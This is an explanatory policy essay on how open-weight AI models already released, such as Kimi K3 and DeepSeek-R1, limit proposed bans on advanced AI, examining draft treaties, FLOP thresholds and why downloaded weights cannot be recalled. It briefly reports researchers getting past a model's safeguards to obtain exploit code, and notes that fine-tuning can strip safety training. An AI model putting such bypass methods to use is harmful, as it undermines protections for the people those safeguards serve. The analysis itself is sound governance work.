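# Open-weight AI models already released and the limits they set on an AI ban

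## Open weights, AI bans and the idea of a floor

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the developer. With most well-known AI products, the developer keeps the weights on its servers and users send requests over the internet. Any proposal to prohibit further AI development has to deal with both kinds, and two events in the summer of 2026 made the difference clear. In June, a US government order led the American company Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide within hours. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, which nobody, including Moonshot, can now switch off for everyone.

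Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

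This was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use under the US Export Administration Regulations to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that a transaction now needs a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations concerns the risk that an item reaches military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Neither had ever been used to restrict the use of a model worldwide. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, from the Harvard Law Review, notes that the Bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote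 use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and that a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23.

Doubtful or not, the order worked at once because no customer held a copy of the weights. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the effect as a "global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The order was also reversible. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew all the controls, and access returned on July 1.

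Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) used the word "recalling" for this. With open weights, recalling has to mean getting every released copy returned or deleted, which is stricter than closing a service or stopping new downloads. Anthropic had never released a copy, so it recalled nothing in that sense.

The reason for the order also bears on open weights. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic answered that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, so the claim deserves some caution. But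 if it is right, the order removed a capability that people could still get from other models, including one whose maker publishes weights. *Kimi K2.7-Code*, a post by AI Tech Connect on a developers' site, dates the release of that model's coding version to June 12, the day of the order.

Moonshot published the weights of the much larger Kimi K3 on Monday, July 27, as the news agency WAM reported in *China's Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). The weights went up on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On the same day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that seven providers were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. The licence on the model's page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*) lets anyone copy, modify, merge, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model. A company that sells access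 to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its revenue passes 20 million dollars over twelve months, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". No clause lets Moonshot recall copies. If Moonshot closed its own service and Hugging Face took down the page, everyone who had already downloaded the files would still have K3.

The two stories may be connected. White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, meaning training K3 on Fable's outputs, as Digital Trends reported in *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If the officials are right, K3 has some of Fable's capabilities, and no letter can switch it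 off. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions "on the table", Lawfare reported. By mid-October, though, the United States had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their makers on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations under trade restrictions, as Zhou wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). Sanctions would fall on Moonshot and on companies that host K3, but would not delete copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

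### Weights, training and FLOP

A language model is a program that carries out a very long calculation. It has a fixed design, called the architecture, and a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To write text, the program converts the words so far into numbers and combines them with the weights, by multiplication and addition, in one layer after another. The result is a probability for every possible next piece of text. The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

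Training sets the weights. The program makes a guess about the next piece of some existing text, measures how wrong the guess was, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the guess better. For a single weight *w* the rule, in its simplest form, is

new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*

where L is the size of the error, ∂L/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows, and η is a small step size. A large training run repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. The numbers that come out mean almost nothing to a human reader, but together with the architecture they are the whole working model. So a person who downloads them gets the product of the entire run without paying for any of it.

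Training has two stages. Pre-training comes first, takes a great deal of computing power, and gives the model its basic abilities. Post-training is all later training that changes the weights, for example to make the model better at following instructions or to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Because much of a model's caution comes from post-training, people who have the weights can undo it with more post-training.

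On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that covers overseas data centres renting out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such limits would hinder the big pre-training runs behind flagship models, whereas losing access to the outputs of American models would slow post-training and the smaller releases between them. One person familiar with Moonshot's operations thought its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. Governments therefore have some control over how fast new open-weight models appear, but the models already released need no further pre-training.

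Inference is running a finished model to get outputs, without changing its weights. The computation in both training and inference is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Regulators use FLOP to measure the size of training runs. China's draft export controls of October 2026 include a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Inference uses far less. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses two FLOP per active weight for each token, or short piece of text, so a model with 100 billion active weights uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would be enough to process some 500 trillion tokens. A law that caps training runs at that size would not restrict the ordinary use of a model that already exists.

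An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Outsiders can run and alter Moonshot's K3, for instance, but they could not repeat its training from scratch because Moonshot has not published the complete training data. Some licences also restrict what users may do.

### What a ban would prohibit

In this debate, a ban means a law or treaty that prohibits developing AI beyond some limit. The narrower proposals target superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at practically every mental task. (VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, now uses the word as a name for AI in general.) Broader ones would stop the development of more capable general-purpose models altogether. Nobody can easily test for superintelligence before it exists, so drafters who want an enforceable rule will tend to limit something measurable, such as the FLOP in a training run or the number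 of advanced chips in one place. The treaty text published in November 2025 by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, takes this approach.

The main worry behind these proposals is loss of control. Developers train a model and then observe its behavior rather than writing its goals line by line. Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to make this process reliable for a system that can outthink the people checking it, and that a mistake with such a system might be impossible to correct. Some supporters stress misuse instead, especially in weapons and cyberattacks. Both groups want a law, and preferably a treaty, because a company or country that stops alone expects its rivals to continue. Opponents reply that a ban would greatly hold back medicine and economic growth and would reward whoever cheats. Others take milder positions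 than a ban. Anthropic, for example, has called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", which the Center for AI Safety discussed in *AISN #75*.

### The floor argument

All of these proposals apply mainly to future training. The floor is the level of AI capability that stays available under a ban because copies of released weights remain in use. Those who think the floor sets a hard limit on any ban reason roughly as follows.

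1. Nobody can recall the copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, state this without qualification in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). The evidence is in "How released weights spread and why they cannot be called back".
2. People can run the copies, and go on running them, without the developer. "What hardware it takes to run a released model" deals with the cost, and "How capable the released models are" with what a user gets for it.
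3. People can improve the copies. Özcan and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, which is post-training on a small, chosen set of examples, can strip out safeguards. Whether it can also add ability is the harder matter, for "What fine-tuning adds to a released model" and "What merging, distillation and added tools contribute".
4. So a ban must accept whatever the copies can do, as a baseline for as long as it lasts. "What ban proposals say about models already released" shows how drafters have handled this, and "What law can still forbid once weights are public" and "Whether a ban must accept released capability permanently" put the conclusion to the test.

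The first three steps are factual claims that can hold to different degrees. Step 4 is a policy claim, and it does not follow from the other three alone. Its word "accept" can mean that the law should grandfather existing models, exempting them from a new prohibition because they existed before it took effect. Or it can mean only that planners should assume someone still has a copy. Governments outlaw many things they cannot eliminate, such as malicious software, and the prohibition still changes what a bank or a cloud company is willing to do openly. A person could therefore grant steps 1 to 3 in full and accept the planning assumption, but reject the exemption.

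Step 2 also has a weak point, because it describes current conditions, in which chips are on general sale and companies are free to host any model. A ban might change both. Joe Khawam makes a related argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). He grants that developers lose control once they publish weights, but maintains that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

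People who agree about the facts draw different lessons from them. For a supporter of a ban, the floor is a reason to hurry, since each new release during the negotiations may raise it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues for keeping a healthy mix of open and proprietary models, so that defensive tools spread widely, and for abandoning export controls that fail. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a middle position. It argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as other developers should. That advice is most useful before a model's weights are published. China's draft controls have the same limitation. They include a threshold of two trillion parameters, which K3 exceeds with 2.8 trillion, but K3's weights had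 been public for almost three months when Shivam reported on the draft in October.

### Three meanings of "floor"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "floor" to mean three different things: what people can possess, what they can run in practice, and what they can build.

The easiest thing to establish is what people can possess, which is the stock of published weights. Keeping a copy takes only disk space, 1.56 terabytes for K3, and the stock only grows unless files are lost. Knowing which weights are available reveals little about what the models can do. K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in a British test of cyber skills, as The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

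In practice, individuals can run only some of the released models. K3 is far too large for an ordinary PC, and Digital Trends expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale. Individuals will mostly have to use it through such hosts, which a government could close because they are businesses with addresses and bank accounts. So the number of people who use a released model today probably overstates how many could use it under a strict ban. This floor rises as hardware gets cheaper and falls if governments restrict chips or if old machines wear out without replacement.

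People could eventually build models from released weights that are more capable than the originals. How capable depends on computing power, data, skill and whether better models are still available to learn from, and a ban would affect some of these much more than others. What people could build is the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on work nobody has done yet. It should also worry supporters of a ban most, because post-training could keep raising the floor until it reaches the level the ban was meant to prevent.

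People often use evidence about one of these to settle another. A large download count is evidence about possession. The price of a multi-GPU server is evidence about what a hobbyist can run, but it is very little evidence about a national laboratory, which can probably run anything it possesses.

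## What ban proposals say about models already released

Most calls to ban superintelligence are short and don't address models that people have already downloaded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had to address them because it is a full draft treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Under the Council, a technical body would run inspections and adjust the numbers in the treaty. The treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, perhaps decades, while people keep using the AI they already have.

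### The MIRI draft agreement

None of the fifteen articles uses the term "open weights." How they would affect released models follows from the definitions and from what the articles leave out. The drafters give their reasons in the commentary.

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training above 10^23 FLOP. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report all code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors can refuse. Developers don't have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP.

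Article II applies that lower limit to every existing model by counting "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training. Without this clause, a company could download a model, give it almost another 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, and describe the work as a new run within the higher limit. The clause restricts each such run to a tenth of that amount.

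Scher and colleagues give their reason for treating old models this way in the commentary to Article IV. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. That figure includes closed models, but they expect that many of the weights will be public. They conclude that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them", while "it is feasible to prevent large modifications to them via post-training". They treat the first claim as obvious and don't argue for it. The second depends on their controls on chips.

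The agreement would leave in use models that nobody could legally build again. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, its successor DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. All three have public weights and exceed the limit. The drafters deliberately set the limit this low as a buffer against better algorithms, which let developers get more capability from the same number of FLOP. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, although those states could scrap the extra ships.

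Nothing in the draft prohibits running an old model. Article V requires anyone with a "covered chip cluster" to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. A cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, or more than their combined 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips). Inspectors check that the chips in these facilities are not doing prohibited training. Article VII refers to "permitted inference", and the commentary gives running existing versions of ChatGPT as an example. Owners of smaller clusters can run any model without being monitored.

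The drafters do not discuss how the memory limit affects released models. They included the limit to prevent people from training a model across many small sites, presumably because each site would normally have to hold its own copy. But under the limit, a model too big for 1,280 GB can run entirely in accelerator memory only at a monitored site. This applies to Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, unless someone shrinks its files. Its users could still reach it through a cloud company, but they might lose access for a while because Article VII orders operators to switch off any chips whose use the technical body cannot verify. The commentary accepts that this may happen until monitoring technology matures, if inspectors cannot be there continuously.

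### What the permission to use old models depends on

Scher and colleagues allow inference because they think existing models are not dangerous enough to need more control. They write that if someone had already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training", which would take much more invasive measures. Their judgement, now more than a year old, was that as of August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much.

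The articles have no procedure for a released model found to be on the wrong side of this line. Article XIII lets the technical body test models that come out of declared training, which leaves out old models that nobody trains any further. Yet according to the commentary to the same article, old models can improve without training. Its example is a new prompting method that makes "an old AI" do much better on an important test. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so none of the FLOP limits apply to it.

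Article XV sets much stricter terms for a country that leaves the agreement. During a twelve-month notice period, the other members must make sure that it will be "unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems", and the article extends this to systems above the agreement's thresholds. Read literally, that would cover the 50 to 100 models that members may keep running. The departing country would also have to give up or destroy its covered clusters. It would still have its copies of the weights and its small clusters, so in practice it could still run the small models but not the large ones.

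Another gap is that a model counts as old if it existed before the agreement took effect, and the drafters do not expect that to happen soon. Their appendix on stages begins with joint declarations by the United States and China, then adds confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries negotiate a ban on training only in the third stage, and the agreement takes effect in the fourth. None of the earlier stages limits the publication of weights, so any model released before the fourth would count as old.

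The draft's rules against proliferation cover chips and the machines that make them. Nothing in the articles forbids a company to publish, after the agreement, the weights of a closed model it trained beforehand, which would raise the level of capability available to everyone without any new training. The drafters come closest to addressing this in a list of steps that governments could take now. These include working with China on standards for open-weight models in relation to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and improving security at AI projects so that terrorists or hostile states cannot get hold of their systems.

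### How well the draft protects its limit on modifications

The drafters say that preventing large modifications is the feasible part, and their figures can be used to check this. They estimate how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the FLOP limits, assuming that the chips use a fast 8-bit number format and are busy half the time. The middle column below is not in their table and is ten times the first column.

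| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Days to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | Days to 10^23 FLOP (ban on post-training) | Days to 10^24 FLOP (ban on all training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 | 73 | 731 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 |

Scher and colleagues defend the 16-chip line on the grounds that someone with an undeclared cluster could reach the monitoring threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the level at which new training is banned, which they call "somewhat impractical". For released models, the post-training limit matters most. The owner of a legal, undeclared cluster that cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025 could feasibly take a downloaded model up to that limit in 73 days and then go past it. That would be a serious breach of the agreement, but the size of the cluster would not prevent it.

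Small clusters are also the last ones authorities would find. Article V gives states 120 days to locate and declare every covered cluster, but according to the enforcement appendix, finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents would take about two years. The owner of a hidden cluster near the top of that range could pass the post-training limit in under two weeks.

Scher and colleagues set their lowest threshold at 10^22 FLOP and leave smaller training runs unsupervised because models trained at that scale "have so far appeared to be innocuous". That reasoning covers models trained from scratch, but not further training of models already released. A person who spends 10^22 FLOP on a copy of DeepSeek-V3 starts from a model that was trained with 300 times as much. The harmlessness of small models trained from scratch is therefore not evidence about how much ability such a run can add, which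 is discussed in "What fine-tuning adds to a released model".

The proposal also has no rule for adding up successive runs. The limits in Article IV all apply to single training runs, so somebody could train a released model in many steps, each just under 10^22 FLOP, without reporting any of them. An inspector might treat the whole series as one run, since Article II defines a training run broadly as "any computational process" that optimises a model's parameters. The drafters could close this gap by adding a sentence.

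A developer could also avoid the lower ceiling by distillation, training a new model on the outputs of an old one. This training is not "performed on" the old model, so the ordinary limit of 10^24 FLOP seems to apply. Inspectors would still have to approve any such run above 10^22 FLOP, and could refuse.

The draft has other defences. The head of the technical body can immediately lower any threshold for thirty days, or for longer if the Council agrees. Article VIII restricts research that would make training much more efficient. Article II presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, and other states could then respond under Article XII with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. A company or a university would take these measures seriously, but an anonymous group with half a million dollars' worth of chips would first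 have to be found. To find clusters of that size, the draft relies mostly on mandatory reporting, sales records, sting operations and whistleblowers.

The claim that states can prevent large modifications therefore looks sound for runs approaching 10^24 FLOP but doubtful for runs around 10^23. Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, calling their numbers guesses, suggesting that the chip limit may have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents, and warning that discovering a much better way to use fine-tuning or inference would be "a major risk to the agreement and its verification".

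### Other treaties and calls for a ban

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, closely resembles the MIRI draft. It has the same three FLOP thresholds and the same definition of post-training, and its articles do not mention released weights either. Two of the differences would loosen the rules for people who use or modify old models. The treaty covers a cluster only if its computing capacity is above 16 H100-equivalents, with no limit on memory, so someone could legally run a very large model in private on slow chips with a lot of memory. If the inspecting agency does not answer a request to train within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, unless the agency has asked for more time.

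The book's draft restricts research more strictly than the MIRI draft does. It restricts work that improves the "efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", as well as "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". This would make it harder for people to run downloaded models more cheaply or fine-tune them at home. The corresponding article of the MIRI draft mentions only training methods that would substantially advance progress toward superintelligence, though its commentary extends the idea to inference algorithms.

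*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that each state prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. The treaty has no exemption for existing models, so keeping a copy of DeepSeek-V3 on a hard disk would be illegal in every member state. In 2023 the prohibition would have covered fewer models than the 50 to 100 that MIRI counted in 2025, and the number grows with each year of delay.

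Miotti's second threshold covers smaller systems, those between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. States must regulate their use as well as their development, and anyone "developing or using" such a system has to show that they follow the safeguards. Applied literally to open weights, this would require someone running a mid-sized downloaded model on a home computer to prove compliance. Miotti also expects the moratorium threshold to fall as algorithms improve, with a review at least once a year. A model published legally could then become illegal to own a few years later.

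The treaty provides no means of finding copies that people have already downloaded. States must report large concentrations of advanced hardware and prepare emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading. The only emergency step Miotti gives as an example is withdrawing access to the model's API, the interface through which customers send it requests over the internet. That works for a closed model but does not affect downloaded weights. Even so, the treaty shows that drafters can prohibit released models rather than exempt them, and accept that many people will not obey.

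A shorter proposal from the campaign group PauseAI (2024) would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed. It counts a model as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. K3 would exceed the parameter limit. The proposal does not mention released weights. A new international agency would have to approve deployment, and could do so only "after no dangerous capabilities are present". This rule assumes that developers seek approval before deployment, but once weights are public, any user can deploy the model without asking.

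Two parts of PauseAI's proposal bear on models already released. New training runs for models above a certain size, such as one billion parameters, would need approval from the agency it proposes. If that includes fine-tuning, the rule would cover work on almost any released language model, however little computing power the work takes. MIRI's limits are set in FLOP and would not cover most of this work. PauseAI also warns that some innovations in how people run models "could drastically change what can be done with existing models", and suggests banning the publication of such methods. MIRI has the same worry about prompting, but PauseAI adds a remedy, which would be very hard to enforce.

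The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, launched in October 2025. It had over 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It sets no FLOP limit. Since no released model is superintelligent, the prohibition would not apply to any of them in their current form. It would cover someone who tried to turn a released model into a superintelligence, but the Statement does not specify when improving a model counts as such an attempt. Its supporters could back either MIRI's treatment of released models or Miotti's.

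| Proposal | Limit on new training | Using released models | Modifying released models | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | 10^24 FLOP | Allowed; the largest only at monitored sites | Approval needed above 10^22 FLOP, banned above 10^23 | "not feasible to prevent people from using them" (commentary) |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 10^24 FLOP | Not mentioned, so allowed | Same limits, but an unanswered request counts as approved | "any training performed on an AI created before this Treaty" |
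| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP, falling over time | Banned above the limit | Banned along with the model | "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" |
| PauseAI | GPT-4 level | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though approval for runs on models above a set size might cover it | "Only allow deployment of models after no dangerous capabilities are present" |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, with no number | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" |

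### Proposals from 2026

MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement repeats the thresholds of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which it compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. It adds that, as of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the proposed ceiling. It doesn't mention released weights, so its readers would not learn that the drafters had given up on stopping the use of those weights.

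The year's largest public appeal, "Pacing the Frontier," came from inside the AI industry on July 28, the day after Moonshot published the weights of K3. The signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their central request is for an international effort on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (quoted in Willison 2026). This request concerns the speed of future work at the leading companies and does not cover models already released. The signatories do not ask for a ban or an immediate slowdown.

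The letter, as reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This still matters for the MIRI draft because, if the companies are right, their newest models are nearing the point at which Scher and colleagues say a treaty must control inference as well as training. The companies were describing their own models, which are mostly closed. How soon released models reach that point depends on how far they lag behind, but if a treaty were delayed long enough, they would reach it before the treaty was in place.

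Willison quotes a statement from Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei signed the letter, that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Anthropic also calls for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". These positions are consistent, because stopping distillation would slow the improvement of open-weight models without affecting those that people already have.

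In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that models above a certain level of capability should need certification of their alignment, meaning how reliably they do what their developers intend. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and tighter controls on chips and distillation aimed at China. *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, points out that the essay never mentions "open weights". Xataka suspects a commercial motive, since cheap open models are pushing down the prices that companies like Anthropic can charge, but gives no direct evidence for one. Its stronger, technical objection is that the owner of a closed model can certify it because they control every copy, while anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model once the weights are out. The rule would mostly burden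 American and European developers who want to publish weights in future. No single owner could vouch for all the copies of K3 and the other open models already in circulation.

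## How released weights spread and why they cannot be called back

Scher and colleagues built their draft treaty on the assumption that nobody can stop people from using models they have already downloaded. Evidence from the past few years supports this assumption for popular models, but it is weaker for very large models and for obscure ones. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good example because researchers have counted much of what happened to it.

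### One release, step by step

DeepSeek uploaded R1 to Hugging Face, where each model has its own page, called a repository. A repository holds the weights, usually split into many files, along with the licence and a description of the architecture. R1's 671 billion weights take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. Hugging Face sends the files to anyone who requests them. As with K3, deleting the page would only stop new downloads.

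*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how people use open language models, counted 24.8 million downloads of R1 by May 23, 2026. That was more than any other model with over 250 billion weights.

Anyone who has the files can publish copies, known as mirrors, on Hugging Face under another name or on another site such as ModelScope, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba. People can also share the files through BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system that cuts a file into small pieces, which downloaders send to each other. There is no central copy to delete, and the file stays available as long as the people connected hold all the pieces between them.

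Other users publish quantised versions, which store each weight with fewer bits to reduce the memory the model needs. At four bits per weight, R1 shrinks to about 335 gigabytes. Chip companies publish quantised versions too. The American company AMD has uploaded many converted versions of very large models, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's article on Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Lambert and Brand exclude the most common formats for home computers from their count of derivative models, because people re-upload small, popular models in these formats so often that they would dominate the count. The bytes in a quantised file differ from those in the original, so a website that searches only for exact copies won't find it.

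People also make derivatives of a released model by fine-tuning it or merging it with others. Some are only adapters, small files of changes that are useless without the original weights, while others contain a complete set of altered weights. DeepSeek also published distilled models alongside R1. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is an Alibaba Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. By May 2026 it had 24.7 million downloads, almost as many as R1. It contains none of R1's weights, so it would still work if every copy of R1 were deleted.

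The copies inside companies are the hardest to count, because a company might download R1 once, put it on hundreds of its own machines and never contact Hugging Face again. Cloud hosts also keep copies to serve their customers. In June 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models accounted for as much as 75.6 percent of the tokens processed with the leading open models on OpenRouter. All of that use ran on hosts' copies, so deleting DeepSeek's Hugging Face page would not have interrupted it.

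### How many copies there are

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent language models, using daily records from Hugging Face. The download figures below are theirs. The derivative counts come from Hugging Face, and the Llama count is an estimate based on a ratio it published.

| Family | Developer | Cumulative downloads | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 942.1 million (March 2026) | 151,448 (August 2026), over 170,000 (November 2026) |
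| Llama | Meta | 476.0 million (March 2026) | about 32,000 (August 2026) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 128.2 million (January 2026) | about 6,000 (2025 or early 2026) |

Constellation Research, an American analyst firm, quotes the August figure for Qwen from Hugging Face's report, which put it at 4.7 times Llama's. Users were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate Qwen would have had between 173,000 and 177,000 by the end of November, which fits the figure of more than 170,000 in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. The DeepSeek count is from Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, which dates it to mid-2025, along with a count of 113,000 for Qwen. But the growth rate suggests that Qwen only reached 113,000 around January 2026.

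Other published figures are much higher. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count from the same month. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, which relies on a Bloomberg story, gives Qwen more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, a month when Alibaba released a new version. Six months at that pace would total about 0.9 billion. The 3 billion figure probably covers many more files than the mainline models Lambert and Brand follow.

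Even a careful download count doesn't measure how many people have a model. Lambert and Brand count any request to the address that serves a model's files as a download. One person can generate hundreds of these, and so can a script that fetches the model every time a programmer tests some code. This inflates the figures for small models most, since they take the least compute to test with. The count also misses copies from ModelScope, torrents and files passed from one person to another, and it records a company's single download as one, however many machines the company then copies the model to.

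Derivatives are somewhat better evidence that someone has the weights, because whoever made one must have had them or rented a machine that did. But a single account can publish thousands of derivatives. The third-largest source on Hugging Face is Unsloth, which specialises in quantised versions and versions ready for fine-tuning. Lambert and Brand also depend on uploaders to tag the model they started from, so their count misses renamed copies that have no tag.

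Academic studies have gone further into the history but face the same limit. Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, combined Hugging Face's entire download record, which starts in June 2020, with a family tree of models compiled partly by hand. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers two million models using the descriptions Hugging Face stores for each. Both studies cover only what passes through one website. Recall depends on how many independent holders still have the files, and nobody knows that number for any popular model.

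### Attempts to withdraw a model

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the anonymous forum 4chan, and users soon put copies on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. CyberScoop reported that the model was easy to download through several torrents and that someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page.

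Meta responded with takedown requests, as Vice reported at the time. On March 20, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. Meta claimed that all or most of the copies other users had made of the project also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. GitHub had no control over the torrents, however. Meta later changed course and released Llama's successors openly, so it never tested how far legal pressure could go.

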